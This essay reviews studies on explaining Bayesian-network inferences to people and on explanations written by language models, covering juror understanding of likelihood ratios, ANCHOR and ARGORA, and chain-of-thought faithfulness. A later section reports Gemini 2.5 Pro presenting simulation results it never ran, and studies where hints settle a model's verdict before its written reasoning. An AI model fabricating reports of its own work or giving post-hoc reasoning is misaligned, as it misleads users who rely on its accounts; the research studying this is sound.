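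Babakov and colleagues tested factor arguments on a wider public. They recruited 124 people with at least some college education and gave them a short introduction to networks, followed by a five-question quiz. About 84% chose the correct direction of cause and effect, but only 65% could identify an example of a node. They then excluded 25 people who scored below four, eight who finished too quickly and three who gave worthless or computer-generated answers, leaving 88 participants.

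Each participant saw one of two car insurance cases. In one, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical costs came to about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first rated the prediction without an explanation and then read a factor argument for it. Most agreed that the reasoning was clear and that the explanation increased their understanding and trust.

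The design of Babakov and colleagues' study cannot support their conclusion that explanations "significantly" improve understanding and trust. They asked different questions before and after the explanation, so the answers cannot show a change. They also had no comparison group and report no statistical test of the ratings. Participants received the explanation just after agreeing that they needed one, which may have encouraged them to say that it helped.

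The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants noticed that the words did not match the numbers on the graph. The explanation of one path ended with the statement that the evidence "weakly raises the likelihood" of severe damage, while the graph showed a rise of more than 40 percentage points. The screen did not make clear that the text described one path and the graph showed the effect of all the evidence. Other participants asked where the starting probabilities came from, or why the medical costs appeared in one path and not in another. These questions show people judging whether the steps are plausible, so the comments support Pearl's claim better than high ratings do.

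In 2022, Butz and colleagues cast users as detectives and compared several ways of explaining Bayesian networks: scenarios in the style of Vlek and colleagues, arguments in the style of Timmer and colleagues, the incremental method, and a description in words of the most probable explanation. According to Nyberg and colleagues, this was the only earlier study of such explanations to measure both what users understood and what they thought of them. Comparing several methods is a better design than testing one new method against no explanation, since almost any explanation can look good next to a bare number.

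### Building a network instead of reading one

People might understand a network better if they built it themselves. BARD is a system for US intelligence analysts in which members of a small team build a Bayesian network together, comment anonymously on one another's work, and write a report on what the evidence supports. It also generates some text about the network for the report. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a five-week experiment with 256 people. Of these, 198 worked in 25 teams using BARD, after two hours of online training, and 58 worked alone with ordinary office software.

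The participants solved one problem about smoking and cancer, one that required explaining away, and one with pieces of evidence that depended on each other. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for observations that a good justification should include. On the three problems, the average team beat the average individual by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. The gap on the second problem widened in the second week, when it began to require explaining away. The individuals had also received training, through webinars on calculating such probabilities with pen and paper.

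However, the BARD users had both a network and teammates, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people working alone with BARD scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than people with a word processor. The gain was 1.4 standard deviations when the researchers counted only the answers to explicit questions and not the justifications. They attribute the gap between the two figures to noise in marking justifications, since people often leave out things they know. But the same gap would appear if people had copied correct numbers from the software without being able to explain them.

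The designers compare a network to a calculator, which draws the conclusions that follow from whatever its users enter. That is a good reason to use one, but it also means that a correct answer doesn't show that the user followed the calculation, only that they described the problem correctly. That is still an achievement, and it suggests that people can make sense of the inputs after a few hours of training. However, about half of the participants in each condition dropped out before the end, so the later results come from the more persistent ones.

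### The perfect egg

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best settings by trying a few combinations and using a probability model to choose what to try next. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The computer suggested settings that were nearly right, and participants had five attempts at each egg.

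Everyone first cooked three eggs without explanations. They then cooked three more with an explanation given as a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text (71 people per format). The success rate rose from 29% to 54%. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, number of attempts, trust or stated understanding.

Part of the improvement may be due to practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The explanations also included hints about the settings. For one egg, participants read that they should leave three settings alone, keep the starting temperature between 32 and 34 degrees on a slider that ran from 0 to 35, and keep the other two settings within similarly narrow ranges. Someone who followed these hints without understanding eggs or probability would still have done much better. All three formats gave the same hints, which may be why the format made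 no difference. The result doesn't carry over easily to Harry's problem, where a reader has to understand how several findings interact.

People's ratings of their own understanding may not reflect what an explanation taught them. Participants' average agreement that they understood how the egg cooker works rose from 3.1 to 3.7 out of 5, but the text explanation covered only which settings to change and by how much, not how the cooker works. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success may have made people feel that they understood. They also report no sign that people relied too much on the explanations, since 44% of those who succeeded had tried values outside the recommended ranges. But every explanation in the study was accurate, so following one could not have harmed anyone.

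### An expert explains a likelihood ratio

In court, an expert witness may report a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that Pearl's upward messages carry. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of an expert's testimony. In some videos, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means. The researchers asked for each participant's odds before and after the testimony, and divided the second figure by the first to measure how much weight the participant had given the evidence.

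Suppose a juror thinks the odds are 1 to 100 that the defendant left a footprint, and an expert reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The juror should now give odds of 10 to 1. If the juror answers 5 to 1, they have treated the evidence as if its likelihood ratio were only 500. If the juror answers 1,000 to 1, this looks like the "prosecutor's fallacy", in which people mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds and ignore what they believed before.

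Participants who heard the explanation were slightly more likely to give the evidence exactly the weight the expert had reported. The explanation did not reduce the share of people whose answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that it improved understanding.

These results count somewhat against Pearl's claim that people find such steps easy to interpret, since participants had only one step to follow and an expert explained it to some of them. Misunderstanding may not be the only cause, because a juror who understands the ratio may still doubt the expert and give the evidence less weight. Thompson and colleagues also discuss whether something other than misunderstanding affected their results. But doubting the expert would not explain answers that match the prosecutor's fallacy, since doubt should lead to lower odds.

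Replacing the likelihood ratio with words can make jurors' judgments worse. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, from the US National Association of Science Writers, describes research in which mock jurors thought a defendant slightly more likely to be guilty after hearing a likelihood ratio of 4.5. When the same evidence was labelled "weak or limited", more than half thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before they heard it. Perhaps they assumed that a prosecutor with better evidence would have presented it.

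Explanations of networks use similar language. A factor argument that calls the effect of a finding "weak" could lead a reader to lower a probability that the program has just raised. Readers can also misjudge numbers. The mock jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating, although the second is 1,100 times as strong. Morrison, Bali and colleagues note in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that past research has mostly studied expressions of the strength of evidence in general rather than likelihood ratios specifically. Program designers therefore have little guidance on whether to use numbers or words.

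### Trusting the explainer

An explanation can also change what people think of whoever gives it. Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, ran experiments on how explanations affect people's confidence in a claim and their view of the explainer's reliability. In one of them, the effect on confidence disappeared once he took perceived reliability into account. This suggests the explanation worked by changing how reliable the explainer seemed, rather than by giving people a separate reason to believe the claim. But the same participants gave both ratings, so some may have believed the claim first and then concluded that its source was reliable.

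If programs have the same effect, a fluent explanation could make people trust a bad network. Judging how good the explanation is may not protect them. *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Colombo, Bucher and colleagues, 2015) reports that in one of two experiments, information about probabilities had a negligible effect on how good people judged an explanation to be. Their judgments depended most on whether the cause seemed credible. A reader might therefore accept "a cat set off his allergy" as readily when its probability is 20% as when it is 80%.

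More trust in a program is desirable only if its advice is good. To test whether explanations help people trust the right programs, a researcher would have to explain both good and bad advice and see whether trust rises when the advice is good and falls when it is bad. The trainees' lower ratings of ALARM's model are weak evidence that explanations can make people more critical, but Suermondt and Cooper included no bad advice in their experiment.

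### Small networks and correct answers

Most of these studies used networks so small that a person could take in the whole graph at once. The beach network has seven variables and the lung network eight. ALARM, with 37, is the main exception. Nyberg and colleagues say their method suits only small networks, because it describes every arrow along a path and every important interaction between findings. Much of the work of explaining a network with hundreds of variables would be choosing what to leave out, which their experiment did not test.

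Nyberg and colleagues also wrote their explanations by hand, following templates that they planned to automate later. A careful writer can avoid an awkward sentence that a program would print. In *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, Tesic and Hahn asked human experts to explain a network's inferences and concluded that the results exposed the limitations of existing algorithms. Success with hand-written text therefore shows what a good explanation could achieve, but it doesn't show how well current programs explain.

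Hardly any of the participants were experts in the subject of the network. The 13 trainees in anaesthesia came closest, and Babakov and colleagues mention an evaluation of the incremental method with 16 medical specialists. Expertise matters because Pearl's argument relies on people knowing the subject. A radiologist, for example, can object to a probability of 0.9 for an abnormal film. Nyberg and colleagues took care to invent a skin condition so that participants could not guess the answers from general knowledge, but this also left participants without the knowledge to judge whether a step was plausible.

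None of these researchers reports planting a mistake in a network's reasoning to see whether people would find it. The experiment described earlier with highlighted line plots, some of which marked the wrong region, shows that such a test is possible. The murder trial would be a good test case. One group could read Pearl's published update, which counts the fingerprint report twice, with each message put into words. Another group could see only the final probabilities. If the steps are as transparent as Pearl claimed, more people in the first group should notice that something is wrong, and some of them should be able to say what.

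## Explanations written by language models

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can describe a network's result more smoothly than any template and can answer follow-up questions. But smooth prose also makes a bad reason harder to notice. Suppose Harry asks why the barking matters, and the model writes:

- The barking raises the probability of a cold from 27% to 45%.
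- This is because a dog in the house rules out a cat.

The first line is correct, but the second is false because the probability of a cat is still 62%. The second line would also mislead Harry later, because a cold would be certain if there were no cat to set off an allergy.

A faithful explanation accurately describes the process that produced the result, whether that was a network's calculation of the 45% or what happened inside the language model when it arrived at the figure by itself. Even a correct account of the dog, the paw marks, the cat and the allergy would be unfaithful if the model had simply reproduced a figure memorized from a textbook.

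*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that works in both cases. The tester changes the factor described as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the result changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a dog ruled out a cat, the barking would make a cold more likely even without the paw marks, but in the network it doesn't.

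### GPT-5.4 explains likelihood ratios

Keppens asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to explain likelihood ratios from four small forensic networks, including the one about a trace on a victim. In the first condition, the model received only the network and any observations, so it had to do the calculation itself. In the second, it also received the exact likelihood ratio and the exact probabilities of the variables under the prosecution's and the defence's hypotheses. The third condition added some of the messages that Pearl's method would send.

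With the network alone, the model calculated each ratio 100 times:

| Network | Correct ratio | Errors in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace on the victim (4 variables) | 37.06 | only small ones |
| Chemical traces after a fire (8) | 1.006 | only small ones |
| Traces on both victim and suspect (14) | 18.07 | nearly half gave about 390 |
| Past offences of an acquitted defendant (5) | 0.66 | four gave about 1.21 |

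In the third network, investigators have already matched a trace on the suspect to the victim and want to know how much a second match, on the victim, adds. The first match makes it more likely that the two people had contact, even if the suspect is innocent, so the second is less surprising. The figure of 390 would be right if nobody had found the first match. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 10 before the second match, a ratio of 18 would raise the probability to 64%, and a ratio of 390 would raise it to 97.5%.

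The model's typical wrong answer also included a justification for ignoring the first match, which was that the relevant variables were independent once guilt or innocence was fixed. Such independence would be a valid reason, but it does not hold in this network. A reader who had learned about conditional independence might find the answer more convincing than a reader who had not.

In the fourth network, the wrong figure of 1.21 makes evidence of innocence look like evidence of guilt. Keppens could not reproduce this error by removing parts of the network, so it is unclear which step failed.

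When the prompt included the computed probabilities, every run gave the correct ratio. This is a modest result, since the prompt contained the ratio and an instruction not to recalculate it. The answers also became shorter, with the average for the acquittal network falling from 818 words to 387.

Some of the reasons were good too. In the fire network, investigators find terpenes, chemicals that could come from a liquid an arsonist spilled or from the floor itself. The model's explanation was that the ratio is close to 1 because the floor has a 0.75 probability of containing terpenes regardless of arson, while arson has only a 0.019 probability of leading to a spill that contains them. A reader can roughly check this, since in the quarter of cases where the floor has no terpenes, a 1.9% chance of a spill adds about half a percentage point, close to the difference between the two hypotheses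 (76.0% and 75.5%).

The model also avoided a common fallacy. When Keppens suggested that the second match made the suspect 18 times more likely to be guilty, it replied that the *evidence* was 18 times more probable if the suspect was guilty than if not. Pearl made the same mistake as Keppens when he described his fingerprint examiner as "80% sure".

### Did Pearl's messages help?

The acquittal network was the main test of the messages. In it, a jury has found a defendant not guilty, and a juror then learns that the defendant has committed offences before. Surprisingly, this supports innocence, which is another case of explaining away. A verdict means that somebody brought a charge. If the defendant is guilty, hard evidence probably explains the charge. If the defendant is innocent, there was probably little hard evidence, so a criminal record becomes a more likely reason for the charge.

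When given only the computed probabilities, the model wrote that past offences had a probability of 11% if the defendant was guilty and 17% if not. This is true but only restates the ratio of 0.66. When given the messages, the model often described hard evidence and past offences as competing explanations for the charge.

This gives Pearl some support. But when Keppens objected that the result was counterintuitive, the model gave almost the same account without the messages. The messages may only have led it to mention the competition sooner. They are also only approximate in a network with loops like this one. Keppens doesn't report how often the account appeared in either condition. His repeated runs measured only the ratios and the length of the answers, and he judged the reasons himself from selected examples. The study is therefore good evidence that a separate program should do the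 arithmetic, but weak evidence that messages improve the explanation.

### Bayes' rule with and without written steps

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more directly whether language models can update by Bayes' rule. In their ProteinWorld task, a model must identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes exactly how each protein behaves, so there is a correct answer that the model cannot have memorised. In a second task, a game of twenty questions about animals, they checked whether a model's beliefs agreed with its own estimates of how likely each answer would be for each animal.

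In the first tests, five fairly small models answered without written reasoning. After a few experiments, their probabilities were far from the correct ones. By the end, all five gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did.

In one example, a measurement was 29 times as probable for one protein as for its only serious rival. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the two proteins 64% and 36%, as if the ratio were 1.8. With written reasoning, it gave 96.7% and 3.3%, which is correct. It listed the figures for each protein, worked out how probable the measurement was under each, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. These intermediate results are likelihoods, like the fingerprint message in Pearl's murder trial, and a reader can check each one. When reasoning models made mistakes on this task, they applied the right rule but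 made arithmetic errors or ran out of space. On the animal game, Gemma's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the sensible method is to simulate many cases. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on one example with four proteins:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Able to run code |
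|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

In the "reasoning only" condition, Gemini chose the right method and described sensible steps for drawing samples. It then reported simulation results, although it had drawn no samples and had no means of running a simulation. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it oversimplified and gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 percentage points of every answer. The code is also a better explanation than the prose because anyone can rerun it.

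Google's interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so even the description of the imaginary simulation is second-hand. Gemma recognised that it couldn't run code and did not invent any output. All the models in the study were small or more than a year old, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Writing out the steps evidently improved Gemma's answer, but some of the steps may have had no effect, and something the text never mentions may have influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a chain from the prompt to the written reasoning to the answer. In Bayesian network terms, the answer should be independent of the prompt once the written reasoning is fixed. If the model can also bypass the written reasoning, the text may be plausible but play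 no part in producing the answer.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a shortcut. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% when the prompt hinted that the writer was not in the wrong. They then cut off each response after every step, had the model finish it many times, and counted how often it reached the same verdict. At least one step changed this proportion by more than 10 percentage points in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In most of the remaining 85%, the hint had probably settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

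They used the same method on mathematics problems, with 50 completions from each point. In one solution, two steps begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest an earlier mistake. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52% to 94%. In the solutions they used to test judges, only about 2% of steps changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

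Du and colleagues then trained other language models as judges to find the important steps from the text alone. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. A perfect judge could have reached about 72% on the correct solutions despite the noise in the measurements. The judges may have done better on wrong solutions partly because the model that wrote them often invented its answer in the last step, which is easy to spot.

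People struggle to identify which step in an AI's reasoning text influenced a later one. When Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

These results don't show that most steps are unnecessary. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance if the model was bound to write it anyway. Gemma's calculation for each protein might well score zero, even though the answer depends on it.

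Deleting a step tests more directly whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on five of six tasks, removing a step from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, the answer changed 24% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the answer changed 54% of the time on school mathematics. This is good evidence that some models use what they write, although deletion leaves a gap that the model would not have left, which could cause some of the changes.

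*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using a probe, a small program trained to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the probe could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the reduction was at most 30%, and the researchers describe the reasoning there as genuine. Remarks such as "wait" or "aha" occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also changed sharply.

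Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In Harry's problem, a model could guess that the barking makes a cold more likely and add reasons afterwards, but it would probably need to calculate to get 45%, unless it had seen the example before.

### Noodles in hot water

Another approach is to have the language model propose the considerations and a Bayesian network combine them. Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, illustrate this with the question of whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or warm water, given some further fact. Their system works in four stages:

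1. The language model writes sentences for and against each answer and extracts up to about 80 factors, such as "reduced cooking time". A program groups them by meaning.
2. For a given fact, the program finds the closest factors, and the language model votes on which of them the fact supports.
3. For each of these factors, the language model estimates φ, the probability that hot water is better given that factor.
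4. Two networks combine the estimates, and the program averages their results.

The simpler network treats the factors as independent, so the odds that hot water is better are the product of φ / (1 − φ) over all the chosen factors. This gives a balance sheet like the one for dyspepsia, so a reader can cross out a factor and recalculate. At this stage the explanation is faithful, because the listed numbers produced the result.

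However, the factors may overlap. One of the facts is that hot water shortens the time noodles spend in the water. ANCHOR links this to six factors, including both "avoiding overcooking/mushiness" and "overcooking prevention". If φ were 0.7 for each of these two (an invented figure), one alone would give a probability of 70%, but the two together would give 84%, even though they express the same idea.

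The second network is meant to reduce this double counting. The language model groups related factors under a hidden variable, here texture. If that variable is "on" with probability 0.8 when hot water is better and 0.2 when warm water is, one factor gives a probability of 62% and both give 71%. The equal average of the two networks still rises from 66% to 78% when the factor is repeated.

The formula also assumes that the language model rated each factor as if the two answers had started out equally likely. Suppose the model instead relies on its general knowledge that hot water cooks noodles better, and gives 0.95 for each of two irrelevant factors. The formula then gives 99.7%. INTERNIST-1 had the same fault when it added up ratings that already reflected how common a disease was. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a few badly estimated factors can dominate the result.

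Readers can find mistakes in ANCHOR's record. For example, the hidden variable for safety contains four factors about water temperature, while "food safety" is under flavour. Cooking a large quantity of noodles activates both "effective breakdown of starches" and "starch breakdown inefficiency". A user can move or remove a factor and see whether the answer changes. But the record doesn't show why the language model considered a factor relevant, or where a φ of 0.7 came from.

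In the main test, a system had to judge which of two facts supported an outcome more strongly, or whether both supported it equally. ANCHOR scored 61%, compared with 47% for the same language model stating its probabilities directly and 33% for guessing. When the researchers used a smaller model to estimate φ, accuracy on four other tests changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. On one of these, about news stories, φ values changed significantly but accuracy hardly did. Two versions of the system can therefore perform about equally well but give users different accounts of how much each factor matters.

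### Removing an argument

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with arguments. Three copies of a language model act as experts. Each proposes an answer and gives arguments that support or attack the answers under discussion. A coordinating model gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1, and a formula calculates the final strength of each answer. To measure an argument's influence, the program disconnects it and recalculates the strengths.

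For example, the experts might discuss whether a report of a ransomware attack is a fake. Suppose the answer "fake" starts with a strength of 0.5. One supporting argument, that the attackers' web address contains the victim's name, has a strength of 0.6. Another, that the report includes no forensic traces, has 0.4. An opposing argument, that the details are plausible, has 0.3. ARGORA's default formula combines the supporting arguments as MYCIN does, giving 0.76, and subtracts 0.3 to get 0.46. It then raises the strength of "fake" by 0.46 of the distance from 0.5 to 1, to 0.73. Without the web address argument, the strength would be 0.55, so that argument contributes 0.18, while the missing traces contribute 0.08. Removing both arguments lowers the strength by 0.38, more than 0.18 and 0.08 combined, so each argument's contribution depends on which others are present, as with Harry's findings.

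The scores here are invented, but Jin and colleagues did test ARGORA on a fake ransomware report that they had made for the purpose. ARGORA detected the web address and three other planted flaws, while two much larger models classified the report as genuine. That is only one case, and the gains on seven standard tests were mixed. ARGORA answered 88% of questions about common misconceptions correctly, compared with 83% for the best simpler method, but did slightly worse than a majority vote on medical questions.

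As in ANCHOR, readers can easily trace the calculation but not the starting scores. The experts are also copies of one model, so three of them may agree because they share a mistake. ARGORA filters out paraphrases and near-duplicates, but this would not catch a shared mistake that the experts defend with different arguments.

An optional last step makes the explanation less faithful. The coordinating model reads a shortened transcript, without the graph, and scores the answers directly. If it scores a different answer highest with enough confidence, the program looks for an argument whose removal would make that answer win. The program can then disconnect the argument and change the decision. It records this, but the argument may have been good, and the graph doesn't show why the coordinating model scored the other answer higher. With the default formula, this step changed accuracy by no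 more than half a percentage point on any test, so it doesn't seem worth making the decision harder to explain.

### Reasons in words, weights in numbers

Cohen and Grinberg objected to programs that kept a number and discarded the reasons behind it. A language model gives reasons in plain words, but a calculation with billions of stored numbers determines how much each reason affects the answer, if at all. Nobody can read those numbers as statements about colds or noodles. The reasoning is therefore still opaque, but users may be less likely to object because GPT-5.4's false note about independence looks like an explanation, while a bare 0.48 obviously lacks one.

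Hybrid systems bring some of the weights into view. What remains hidden is the origin of each estimate, and this is very close to the original complaint. ANCHOR's φ for "overcooking prevention" is in the same position as the investment expert's 0.6 for elderly clients who dislike risk. A user can ask the language model to justify its number, but the experiments on written reasoning give grounds for doubting the reply. (The expert's reply might not have been faithful either.)

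A language model has one advantage over the expert, because a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times and change one fact at a time. If its estimate for an elderly client falls when the researcher makes the client very rich, wealth affects the estimate, whatever reasons the model gives. This recovers part of what Cohen and Grinberg thought was lost when uncertainty is expressed as a number.

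The comparison works only if the model's answers are consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked in a single conversation, Gemma's answers did so in only one of 30 scenarios. But the model's earlier answers were then part of its input, so it could make the new ones fit. A researcher who wants to know how much wealth matters therefore has to either risk contradictory answers or accept ones that are not independent.
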